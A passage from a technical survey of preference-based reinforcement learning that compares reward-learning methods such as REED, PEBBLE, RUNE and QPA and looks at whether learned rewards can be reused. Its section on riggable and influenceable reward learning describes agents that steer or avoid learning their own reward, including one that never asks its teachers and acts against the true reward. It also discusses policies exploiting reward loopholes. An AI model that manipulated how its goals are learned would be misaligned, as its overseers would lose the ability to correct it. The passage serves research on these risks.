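The variance also depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward cuts the variance to a quarter without changing which behaviour the model favours. If REED produced a narrower range of rewards than PEBBLE with 50 labels, this alone would lower its variance. The function that limits the rewards can also hide changes in its input. When the input rises from 3 to 6, the reward only rises from 0.995 to almost exactly 1.

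A better measure would first put the rewards on a common scale. For every version of the reward model, the program could subtract the average reward over a fixed set of transitions and divide by the standard deviation. For two versions of the model, the average variance would then be

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their rewards. Either shift in the table would give 0, and the reversal would give 1, the highest possible value. The constant reward would have no score at all because its standard deviation is zero. EPIC, the distance that Tien and colleagues used to compare learned and true rewards, builds on the same correlation.

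Even this corrected variance ignores the order of the reward values. Over ten updates, one transition's reward might stay at 0 for the first five and at 0.5 for the rest, while another's alternates between 0 and 0.5. Both have a variance of 0.0625, although the first reward changes once and the second changes nine times. The average squared change between consecutive updates does differ, at about 0.03 for the single jump and 0.25 for the alternation. A critic can adjust to a single jump, and the jump may be a correction that the policy needs.

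Comparing the predictions with the simulated labeller's true reward could help distinguish corrections from noise. If the predictions became more accurate whenever they changed, low variance would be a fault. Metcalf and colleagues assessed reward quality by freezing the learned rewards and training new policies on them, but they did not report the accuracy of successive versions alongside the variance.

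### Cause or by-product?

Metcalf and colleagues propose that steadier rewards help the policy learn. Low variance in the rewards could instead be a result of the better policy. If better features make the rewards more accurate, the policy improves sooner and settles into a regular gait, and the reward model then has less new behaviour to adjust to.

REED's advantage on the Quadruped is hard to attribute mainly to stability. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the similar variances at 500 labels and above to the policies performing more similarly there. That is true on the Walker, where distillation REED's advantage over PEBBLE shrinks from 0.45 with 50 labels to 0.12 with 500. On the Quadruped, however, the advantage doubles from 0.27 to 0.54, so it is larger at 500 labels, where REED made little difference to the variance.

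REED's frozen rewards also worked better than PEBBLE's for training new policies. Since frozen rewards don't change, at least part of REED's benefit must come from which behaviour its rewards score highly rather than from their stability.

One could test whether instability itself is harmful by drawing a random number after each labelling session, adding it to every reward, and relabelling the buffer. In tasks with endless episodes, these shifts raise the variance but leave the best policy unchanged. If REED's policies got much worse when the shifts raised its variance to PEBBLE's level, instability would be harmful. If they barely changed, REED's lower variance would be unlikely to explain its success.

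### Training on labelled segments only

Testing the exposure hypothesis requires a version of REED that predicts next states but does not train on all transitions. The simplest version would keep the same network, loss and labels but train the encoder only on the labelled segments. For the Walker with 50 comparisons, the encoder would train on at most 5,000 transitions, compared with roughly 200,000 by the last labelling session in ordinary REED. If the rewards were just as stable, that stability would be due to the prediction task rather than exposure to the rest of the buffer.

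The amount of training complicates this comparison. Matching ordinary REED's roughly 333,000 updates in that last session would take about 800 passes over 5,000 transitions and could overfit badly, but keeping to REED's usual 20 passes would mean only about 8,300 updates. An extra condition with 5,000 transitions from random points in the buffer would help, because it would match the labelled condition in amount of data and number of updates. Any difference between the two would then come from which transitions the encoder sees.

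Before training any new policies, researchers could run all these conditions on one recorded sequence of transitions and labels, then compare the reward models' predictions on the same held-out transitions for stability and accuracy. This would answer the question about reward estimates without a better policy changing the data.

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the variance test in 2025 or 2026. The direct evidence is still one plot, covering two robots, from the group that proposed the method.

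## How does the policy's exploration shape what the reward model learns?

REED trains the reward model on everything the policy experiences, which depends on what the policy explores. The rewards steer the policy, the policy's behaviour fills the replay buffer, and the labeller sees only clips from the buffer. An early mistake in the rewards can therefore keep the policy from collecting the data that would correct it.

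### An error that prevents its own correction

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B. The true reward is 1 for A and 2 for B. The reward model correctly predicts A's reward, and the policy always takes the action with the higher predicted reward.

If the reward model overrates B at 3, the policy takes B, and clips of B enter the buffer next to older clips of A. For one-step clips, the model predicts that the labeller will prefer B to A 88% of the time. A labeller whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula prefers it only 73% of the time, so with enough comparisons the predicted reward for B falls to about 2. (A labeller who always picks B would never reveal the error, but the policy would be taking the better action anyway.)

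If the reward model underestimates B's reward as 0, the policy takes A. Every comparison is then between two clips of A, so the labels contain no information about B. The estimate stays at 0, and the agent loses 1 per step, a discounted total of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Underrated behaviour can therefore stay underrated for the whole run, whereas overrated behaviour gets corrected because the policy tries it and the resulting clips are labelled.

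Real policies are not completely greedy. If B has an estimated value of 0 and the alternative has 1, soft actor-critic still takes B 27% of the time when $\alpha$, which controls its randomness, is 1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a common starting value, it takes B about once in 22,000 steps, which is roughly once between two labelling sessions on the Walker. Randomness also helps less when the better behaviour requires a sequence of unlikely actions. If standing up takes ten such actions in a row, each with a probability of 27%, about two attempts in a million succeed.

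Training on all transitions cannot help with an action B that the agent has never taken, because REED's dynamics loss needs a recorded next state and the buffer has none for B. The encoder and reward head will still produce a reward for B, but it will be a guess. Once the agent has tried B, training on all transitions can help even if nobody has labelled B, provided that B leads to much the same next state as a labelled action.

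### Exploring before there is a reward

One remedy is to make the agent try many things before the reward model has any influence. PEBBLE's initial exploration does this. Its reward is based on the entropy of the visited states, which measures how widely the agent spreads its visits:

$$\mathcal H(s) = -\mathbb E\big[\log p(s)\big],$$

where $p(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$. Nobody can compute $p(s)$ directly for a robot with many joints, so Lee and colleagues estimate it from distances. In a region the agent has often visited, stored states lie close together, and in a new region they lie far apart. The exploration reward is therefore

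$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the replay buffer. The program also divides this reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation.

With $k = 5$ and without that last division, a Walker lying in a familiar position whose fifth-nearest neighbour is 0.1 away gets a reward of $\log 0.1$, or −2.3. If it gets halfway up and the fifth-nearest neighbour is 2 away, the reward is 0.7. As it keeps returning to that posture, the buffer fills with similar states and the reward falls, so the agent has to find different states to get a high reward again.

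In the two-action case, this would make the agent take B before any reward model could rule it out. Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit of exploration on the Quadruped to the labeller seeing more diverse behaviour. But after exploration, the main training run also starts with a policy that can already move and a buffer of varied transitions, so the more diverse clips may explain only part of the gain.

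The exploration reward also doesn't depend on the task. An odd way of lying down gets the same reward as a promising half-step if both are equally far from earlier states. The agent explores this way for only about 10,000 steps, and it is unlikely to reach a good stride in that time. PEBBLE then stops using the exploration reward, and only the randomness of soft actor-critic keeps the agent trying new actions.

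### Choosing which stored clips to label

The program can also select its questions carefully. Ideally, it would select the question whose answer is expected to improve the agent most. Lee and colleagues note that computing this expected improvement, called the expected value of information, is intractable because it requires averaging over everything the updated policy might do. Practical methods instead select questions whose answers are likely to change the reward model.

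Disagreement sampling ranks pairs by the variance of the reward models' predictions:

$$\operatorname{Var}_i\big(P_i[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]\big),$$

where $P_i$ is the prediction of reward model $i$. Take three versions of the two-weight Walker with weights on speed of −0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Show them a 50-step clip of walking at 1 m/s and an equally upright clip of standing still. The sums differ by −10, 10 and 5, so the first model is almost certain that the labeller will prefer standing, and the other two are almost certain of the opposite. The pair ranks near the top, and the labeller's answer exposes at least one wrong weight.

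Entropy sampling, PEBBLE's default, instead picks pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half. If all three models give 0.5 for two nearly identical strides, entropy sampling ranks the pair first and disagreement sampling ranks it last. The reward model would probably learn little from an answer about such a pair.

In the tests by Lee and colleagues, entropy sampling and disagreement sampling helped only on the harder Quadruped task. Neither rule can select behaviour that is missing from the buffer. Until the Walker first moves forward, all its clips have a speed of zero, and the three models make the same prediction for every pair if they differ only in their weight on speed.

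### Rewarding the policy for uncertainty

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the same disagreement to guide the policy. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus to the predicted reward:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t.$$

Here $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of three reward models' predictions. The agent gets a bonus for behaviour on which the models disagree, so it seeks out that behaviour, which then becomes available for queries. After every labelling session, the program recomputes the mean and the bonus for the whole buffer.

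Liang and colleagues set $\beta_0$ to 0.05 and limit each reward to between −1 and 1, so the bonus can never exceed 0.06 per step. It can change which behaviour the policy favours when predicted rewards are similar, but it could not overcome a gap of 1 like the one in the two-action case. Its weight also decays, halving about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps at the three decay rates they tried ($\rho$ = 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001).

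RUNE also depends on the models disagreeing about behavior the labels don't cover. Liang and colleagues train all three on the same labels, with different initial weights and different random batches. B earns a bonus if the models happen to give it rewards of −0.4, 0 and 0.4, but no bonus if all three give it 0, even though no label supports that estimate.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm and a scripted labeller that never made mistakes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final success rate over five runs. The last row uses PrefPPO, the on-policy method, instead of PEBBLE.

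| Task | Labels | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Button Press (PrefPPO) | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

All the differences favour RUNE, but a few runs could account for them. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give exactly 0.80 ± 0.40, so the gain on Sweep Into may be due to a single run. Liang and colleagues also tuned RUNE's exploration settings and reported the best results, but kept PEBBLE's original settings.

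The RUNE paper also compares its method with three bonuses that don't use the labels: one for unusual states, one for transitions that a dynamics model predicts badly, and one for transitions on which several dynamics models disagree. All three made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE helped more. On Door Open, RUNE's learned reward was also closer to the true reward by EPIC distance. The paper measured this distance on transitions from a random policy, so it reflects broad accuracy more than accuracy on skilled behaviour.

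RUNE did less well in a later comparison by Metcalf and colleagues, who ran it with its published settings and measured each policy's share of ground-truth performance throughout training. On Walker with 50 labels, RUNE scored 0.23 and plain PEBBLE 0.21. But RUNE scored lower than PEBBLE on Cheetah-run with 500 labels (0.61 against 0.86) and on Button Press with 10,000 labels (0.45 against 0.66). On Sweep Into, where Liang and colleagues had reported a clear gain for RUNE, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. The two groups used different measures and partly different tasks, but RUNE's benefit is evidently not general.

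### Should the labeller judge recent behaviour?

Disagreement sampling and RUNE are both designed to reduce uncertainty wherever it occurs. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues that this can waste labels, because a query may improve the reward model's average accuracy over all behaviour without improving its accuracy on anything the current policy does.

In the paper's first example, an agent has to move across a flat square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), changing each coordinate by at most 1 per step. The labeller compares only eight pairs of five-step segments, one pair per session. The segments PEBBLE chose at random or by disagreement typically showed places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much faster when PEBBLE chose segments from recent behaviour.

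The proposed method, called QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. It draws queries at random from the latest trajectories only, ten of them in most tasks. PEBBLE drew its queries from a store of 100.
2. It takes half of the critic's training data from those same recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer, until the labels run out.
3. It cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same answer, to get more training examples from each label.

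It also uses one reward model instead of three, since it no longer measures disagreement. The table gives average final returns over five runs with a scripted labeller. SURF is the method that guesses labels for unlabelled pairs, and the last column shows soft actor-critic trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
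| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |

The gain over PEBBLE on the Walker with 100 labels is more than four standard errors. The gap on the Quadruped is only about one standard error because the runs varied so much. The Humanoid hardly learned to stand with any of the learned rewards.

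QPA changes several things at once, so these results cannot show how much the queries matter. In a cleaner test on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, PEBBLE was given QPA's recent queries but none of its other changes. The current policy assigned a much higher probability to the actions in the queried clips, and returns improved considerably. In another test, performance declined when 20% or 50% of QPA's queries came from the whole buffer.

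A short calculation in the paper's appendix explains why accuracy on current behaviour should help. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the transitions the current policy produces, and the critic adds an average error of at most $\delta$. The estimated values are then wrong by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \delta$$

on average over those transitions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in the values.

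This bound does not apply to behaviour the policy avoids. The greedy agent in the two-action case takes only A, and its reward model is exactly right about A. Both errors can be zero even though the agent earns half of what it could. Recent queries would not help, because they would all show A.

The test with 20% and 50% of queries from the whole buffer is weaker evidence against broad coverage than it looks, because the extra queries covered only states the agent had already visited. They were drawn at random from everything it had done, much of it early failure. The results support labelling the policy's current behaviour but leave open how widely the policy should explore. Performance suffered when the researchers removed soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness from QPA, and they stress that exploring the environment is separate from exploring through queries.

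Queries can also be too recent. Two clips from the same few trajectories may be nearly identical, so the labeller's answer carries little information. The researchers suggest this is one reason the smallest buffers did not always work best. At the other extreme, a buffer of 50 trajectories gave no improvement on Quadruped-run.

The reward model's accuracy also depends on how long labelling continues. Recent queries keep the model accurate near the current policy, and the next labelling session can correct it after the policy changes. After the last session, it can no longer be corrected, as the experiments with frozen feedback showed. On the Quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving after the labels ran out. With labels throughout training, it scored higher than the true-reward agent on Quadruped-run. A sensible compromise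 might be to save some labels for behaviour the policy is likely to reach later, although nobody can reliably predict what that will be.

REED works with either choice. It trains the features on all stored transitions, so the few labels could go mostly to recent behaviour. Neither group tested that combination.

### When the policy helps to fit the reward

In these methods, the policy affects the reward model by supplying its data. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) writes this dependence into the training objective. Its inner problem finds the best policy $\pi_x$ for a reward with parameters $x$, and its outer problem chooses $x$ to fit preferences between segments that $\pi_x$ produces:

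$$\min_x\ \mathbb E_{\sigma^1,\sigma^2 \sim \pi_x}\big[\ell(x;\sigma^1,\sigma^2)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss.

Because the parameters $x$ appear twice, changing them can lower the loss either by making the reward better at predicting the labeller's answers or by leading the policy to produce clips whose comparisons are easier to predict. Comparisons are easier to predict when a Walker strides in some clips and lies still in others than when it always strides well. An optimiser that followed the full derivative could therefore favour a reward for erratic behaviour. Ordinary preference learning avoids this by treating the collected clips as fixed while fitting the reward.

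Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), give the policy's training a more direct role. Their method judges a reward function partly by the critic it produces. It first turns the critic's values into a preference prediction,

$$P_\theta[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{\exp Q_\theta(s^0_0,a^0_0)}{\exp Q_\theta(s^0_0,a^0_0) + \exp Q_\theta(s^1_0,a^1_0)},$$

where $s^0_0$ and $a^0_0$ are the first state and action of segment $\sigma^0$. If the critic values the two first steps at 41 and 40, it predicts a 73% chance that the labeller prefers $\sigma^0$. The program then uses the labelled pairs as follows:

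1. It makes a copy of the critic and trains the copy for one step on the current rewards.
2. It compares the copy's preference predictions with the labeller's answers.
3. It works out how a change in each reward would have changed the copy, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the copy's errors.
4. It trains the real critic and the policy on the adjusted rewards.

The third step raises a stored transition's reward if a higher reward would make the critic agree better with the labeller. The reward model also trains on the ordinary preference loss. Liu and colleagues keep both losses because the ordinary one ties the rewards to the labels, while the third step's loss is meant to produce a more accurate critic and a better policy.

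The method did help when labels were few. In the comparison by Metcalf and colleagues, its share on the Walker with 50 labels was 0.38, well above PEBBLE's and well below REED's. But they also warn that researchers should check whether the method lets the policy influence and bias how the reward is learned.

The formula for $P_\theta$ shows how that could happen. The labeller judges what happened in the segment, but the critic's value depends on what the *current* policy would do after the segment's first action. Suppose two old segments start from the same crouch with almost the same push, but the Walker strides off in one and trips later through a bad action in the other. The labeller prefers the first. A policy that now walks well would recover from either start, so a correct critic gives both nearly the same value and predicts a 50% preference. Meta-Reward-Net treats this as an error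 and changes the rewards to push the two values apart.

In ordinary preference learning, two runs with the same labelled clips fit their rewards to the same data, whatever their policies do. In Meta-Reward-Net, the fit also depends on each run's critic. REED's reward model depends on the policy too, though less strongly, because policies that visit different states train different encoders. But REED's dynamics loss doesn't depend on value estimates, so it doesn't directly push the reward model toward rewards that suit the critic.

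### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact definitions of influence over a reward for an agent that learns its reward function and acts on it in the same lifetime. A learning process $\rho$ assigns probabilities to possible reward functions $R$ given a complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations.

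The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the world, and the history is merely evidence about which world the agent is in. Formally, there has to be a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the agent's prior belief about environments.

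The process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change what it will learn on average. Let $e_\rho(h)$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h$. From any partial history $h_m$, the expected result

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

must then be the same for every policy $\pi$. If it is not, the process is riggable.

In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents.

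| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently gives either answer with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

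When the parents agree, the child only discovers a fact. When their answers are independent, the choice of parent makes no difference on average, but it does in any world where they disagree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", banking and medicine would each have to be the right career in that world. Both can't be, so no rule $\eta$ exists. A child who knows both answers in advance can choose the reward by choosing which parent to ask.

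A riggable process can make an agent act against every reward it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. In a small simulated version, Armstrong and colleagues also found an agent that avoided learning. Both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent gave each career a probability of one half until it asked. It went for the banker's money without asking, and valued this at 4.9. Under the doctor reward, which it would have learned from either parent, the true result was −0.1.

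Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, and it can go badly wrong. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it aims to lose. Either way, the goal is equally likely to be a white victory or a black one, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

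Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, and therefore the same best behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The chess agent's behaviour is still unacceptable, so some uninfluenceable processes have rewards nobody would want.

One proposed way to make any process uninfluenceable is to define the right reward as the one the process *would* have learned under a fixed default policy. The agent can then gather evidence about that reward but cannot change it. For the Walker, this might mean fitting the reward only to clips of some default behaviour. If the default policy flails on the ground, those clips would contain little information about walking, so preventing influence would deprive the reward model of the fresh labels it needs.

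### Does an ordinary agent steer its own reward?

Ordinary preference-based training meets one condition of this theory, since the learned reward depends on the policy's behaviour and the process is usually riggable in the formal sense. Suppose B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. A perfectly calibrated learner would estimate its value at 1 before trying it and, on average, at 1 afterwards, so trying B would not change the expected reward. A neural network might instead estimate 0 until the agent tries B. The average final estimate is then 0 for a policy that avoids B and 1 for a policy that tries it.

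But the danger Armstrong and colleagues describe also requires an agent that knows how its reward is learned and plans for the reward it will eventually learn. PEBBLE's critic instead adds up rewards from the current reward model as though that model were permanent. It doesn't account for the next labelling session, and because PEBBLE relabels its buffer, the stored rewards don't show how earlier sessions changed them.

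The labeller is also outside the simulated world. The Walker's state contains joint positions and speeds, and its actions push joints, so the Walker cannot pressure or mislead the labeller except through what the clips show. A scripted labeller is even harder to influence, because it always adds up the same true reward. These protections weaken if an agent can observe the people who train it, affect their answers, or predict how those answers will change its reward. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable.

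Accidental data bias and deliberate steering can look alike to an observer, because in both the agent avoids some behaviour and the labeller never judges it. The two-action case shows one way to tell them apart. The greedy agent avoids B because the reward model underrates it, even though a label would raise B's predicted reward from 1 to 2. An agent planning to steer its reward would try B immediately. It would avoid only the labels it expected to lower its reward, as the agent that never asked its parents did.

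Exploration bonuses and better queries can correct an accidental gap in the data, but they would not remove a planning agent's incentive to choose its own reward. The agent could use what it learned from exploring to choose that reward more effectively.

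## Does the learned reward still work without the policy it was trained with?

Even if a policy walks well, its reward model may not be able to train another policy to walk. During joint learning, the reward model changes after each labelling session, and the program usually keeps only the last version. An early version may have taught the Walker to stand, and a later one to stride. By the end, the Walker no longer lies on the ground, so the final reward model can misjudge lying down without harming the policy.

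Suppose the final reward model gives 0.8 per step for walking and, by mistake, 0.9 for shuffling along on the knees, which appears in no labelled clip. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted returns are 80 and 90. The original policy was already walking when the mistake arose, and small random changes to a stride don't turn it into a shuffle, so it keeps walking. A new policy starts on the ground, may well find the shuffle first, and would then keep shuffling because that has the higher return.

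*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains how this problem arose in learning rewards from expert demonstrations. Older methods trained a policy to completion after every reward update, which tested whether the current reward could produce a good policy. Newer methods, such as adversarial imitation, improve the policy only a little between updates. This saves much simulation but no longer ensures that the final reward can train a good policy from scratch. When Sapora and colleagues trained new policies on the final rewards of a standard method, a simulated four-legged robot ended with a negative true return, and three other robots stopped improving at a poor level. PEBBLE also alternates small amounts of reward and policy training, but its labels, unlike an adversarial reward, do not change as the policy improves.

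### Freezing the reward and starting again

Relearning directly tests whether a learned reward works without its original policy. Researchers freeze the reward model, train a randomly initialised policy on it, and score that policy by the true reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) focuses on this test. Ibarz and colleagues had earlier found severe failures in three of nine Atari games.

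Relearning matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward, perhaps with a different network, a stronger learning algorithm or a robot with slightly different limbs. It matters much less to someone who only needs a policy for the training environment, since they can keep the trained policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this but argue that a method that is useful only in this way has not really learned a reward function. They call it at most a way of learning a policy from preferences, with the reward helping during training.

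Relearning can also serve as an audit, because inspecting a reward model may not reveal what it will make a policy do. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model for a grid world that closely matched the true reward on transitions like its training data, although it computed something different. In a changed environment it would have drawn the agent to an object that destroyed the goal. The paper concludes that existing interpretability tools can show when and how a reward's output changes but cannot directly predict the effect on behaviour. (Its reward models learned from true reward values and not from preferences.)

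When a new policy trained on a learned reward behaves badly, there are two possible causes. The reward may favour the wrong behaviour, or it may favour the right behaviour but give an untrained policy too little guidance to find it. Comparing the new policy's score on the learned reward with the original policy's helps to tell these apart, as in the experiments of Tien and colleagues. If the bad new policy scores higher, it has exploited a flaw in the reward, and if it scores lower, it has failed to optimise the reward.

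### More policy training, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues tested relearning on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for large actions. Their method resembled PEBBLE and also relabelled stored transitions, but it skipped the initial exploration. It used one reward network and chose clips at random. A simulated labeller made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips over 50 rounds, choosing according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

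McKinney and colleagues varied how long the policy trained between rounds while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, so the interval between rounds ranged from 20,000 to 160,000 steps. For each total, they ran reward learning ten times and then trained five new policies on each frozen reward.

More training raised the original policy's true return but lowered the new policies' true return. Choosing a setting by the original policies alone would therefore have selected the least reusable rewards. The results appear as learning curves with 90% confidence bands, without a table of returns. The 50 relearning runs in each setting use only ten independent reward models, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent runs would be.

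McKinney and colleagues suspect that the extra training changed which behaviour the labeller compared. They plotted the true rewards of the labelled segments from example runs. The segments clustered at high rewards after 8 million steps, but covered the range of rewards much better after 1 million.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose the Cheetah needs 500,000 steps to learn to run well, and each round of comparisons uses behaviour from the latest stretch of training. In a 1-million-step run, about 25 of the 50 rounds take place while it is still learning, giving about 1,000 comparisons of poor or middling behaviour. In an 8-million-step run, only three rounds do, giving about 120. Nearly all the other comparisons are between two examples of good running.

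Such labels may be enough to refine a good gait, but a new policy begins by falling over. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model overfits to high-reward behaviour and guides a new policy poorly, particularly because few comparisons cover the steps between bad and good running. They did not test this by varying the mix of labels while keeping the amount of policy training fixed. Longer training also gives the policy more time to exploit each version of the reward, so the mix may not be the only cause. The curves show only the true return, so we can't tell from them whether the new policy exploited loopholes in the reward or was poorly guided by it.

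### Spurious rewards in an empty room

McKinney and colleagues ran another experiment that makes the cause of failure easier to see. An agent earns reward for staying inside one of two rooms on a 20-by-20 grid, which is divided by a wall with a two-cell gap. The reward model learns from 2,500 comparisons of 30-step segments. To relearn a policy, they solved for the best one under the learned reward, with a small allowance for randomness, so too little training cannot explain a failure.

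Over 20 runs with a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Averaging hardly changed the original policies' performance, so its benefit would not have shown up in the usual evaluation, which tests only those policies.

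The original policies mostly stayed inside, so the outside room got few labels. A network can give an unfamiliar cell a high reward by accident, and if that reward exceeds every reward inside, the best policy under the learned reward goes there. Suppose the predictions for 200 outside cells vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the best inside cell gets 2. The largest outside prediction will average about 2.7, which is enough to draw the agent outside. Averaging five networks with independent errors divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt5$, which lowers the average largest prediction to about 1.2, so the agent stays inside without any new labels.

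McKinney and colleagues tested the ensemble only in this grid world, so it is unknown whether it would have prevented the HalfCheetah failures. They also trained policies for longer in a smaller grid, where the agent had to reach a corner, and found no significant increase in relearning failures. After 400,000 steps, the learned rewards had moved further from the true reward by EPIC distance, but the new policies did not perform worse.

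Their explanation is that a grid-world policy either finds the best behaviour for each version of the reward or explores so little that reward learning fails. In the first case, the original policy has already done what a new one would do, so any loophole in the reward should show up during joint training. This resembles the older demonstration methods, which trained the policy to completion after each reward update.

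McKinney and colleagues also caution that their environments and rewards are simple. HalfCheetah's reward is close to linear in the network's inputs, and the Atari failures may have a different cause. They leave open whether ensembles and shorter policy training would help at larger scale.

### Reusing REED's rewards

Metcalf and colleagues found much less trouble when they reused rewards. They trained reward models with PEBBLE, with and without REED's distillation loss, then froze them and trained new policies with soft actor-critic. They compared these policies with the jointly trained ones and with policies trained on the true reward. The tests used 50 to 1,000 labels for the Walker and up to 2,000 for the Quadruped. The results with a labeller who made no mistakes were as follows:

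| Task | Reward model | New policy compared with the jointly trained one |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | PEBBLE | Usually slightly worse |
| Walker | REED | Usually slightly worse, but not with 200 labels |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | Worse, equal or better, depending on the number of labels |
| Quadruped | REED | Equal with 200 labels, better with more |

REED's frozen rewards generally produced better policies than PEBBLE's. But Metcalf and colleagues took the small losses on the Walker task as a sign that both kinds of reward model had overfitted to the transitions from their own training runs. From the two tasks together, they concluded that REED is less prone to overfitting. They published only learning curves, so it is hard to say how large the losses were or how strongly the curves support that conclusion.

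A new policy can do better than the original because its critic never has to unlearn values based on earlier rewards. On the Quadruped with more than 200 labels, new policies learned faster from REED's reward than from the true reward, which surprised Metcalf and colleagues.

A learned reward can be easier to learn from than the true reward if it also pays for progress. Reward shaping does this on purpose by adding

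$$F(s,s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ scores how promising a state is. If $\Phi$ is the Walker's uprightness, rising from 0.2 to 0.3 earns an extra 0.1, and sinking back costs 0.1. In the version that Sapora and colleagues use, these extras sum to zero over an episode, so the best policy does not change. They searched for a good $\Phi$ by trial and selection, and agents learned faster with it than from a hand-written reward alone. REED's reward may have had a similar effect by accident, though Metcalf and colleagues did not check.

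The reuse test is consistent with the HalfCheetah result because its conditions were milder. On the Walker, labelling sessions were 20,000 steps apart, which matches the shortest interval that McKinney and colleagues tried, and labelling ended while the policy was still learning. Averaging three reward networks may also have suppressed some spurious rewards in both PEBBLE and REED.

The test also doesn't show why REED's rewards transferred better. REED's policies improved faster during joint training, so the labeller compared different clips. The advantage could come from features trained on every transition, from more useful comparisons, or from both.

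### Old behaviour and current behaviour

A reward model trained on everything the policy experiences learns from the policy's latest behaviour, which helps keep the reward accurate for the current policy. It also learns from the falling, crawling and lunging of early training, which a new policy will repeat even though the original policy has stopped doing it. The HalfCheetah result suggests that labels can closely track the current policy's behaviour and still produce a reward that a new policy cannot use. If so, querying only recent behaviour, as QPA does, could improve the policy being trained but make its reward harder to reuse.

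Early transitions might help REED's encoder extend the labels to a new policy's first attempts. Metcalf and colleagues did not try removing the early transitions, and McKinney and colleagues did not try adding unlabelled ones, so neither study directly tests whether keeping old behaviour makes a reward reusable.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) provides some evidence, using a method that starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction from preferences. Each comparison pairs a trajectory from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy, so the data always include behaviour that the current policy may have abandoned. When half of the comparisons instead used only trajectories from the current policy, learning became less stable and needed more labels, although the final result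 improved in a simulated pandemic. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one. The paper attributes this to the random policy's coverage of states and actions, which matters more than its performance.

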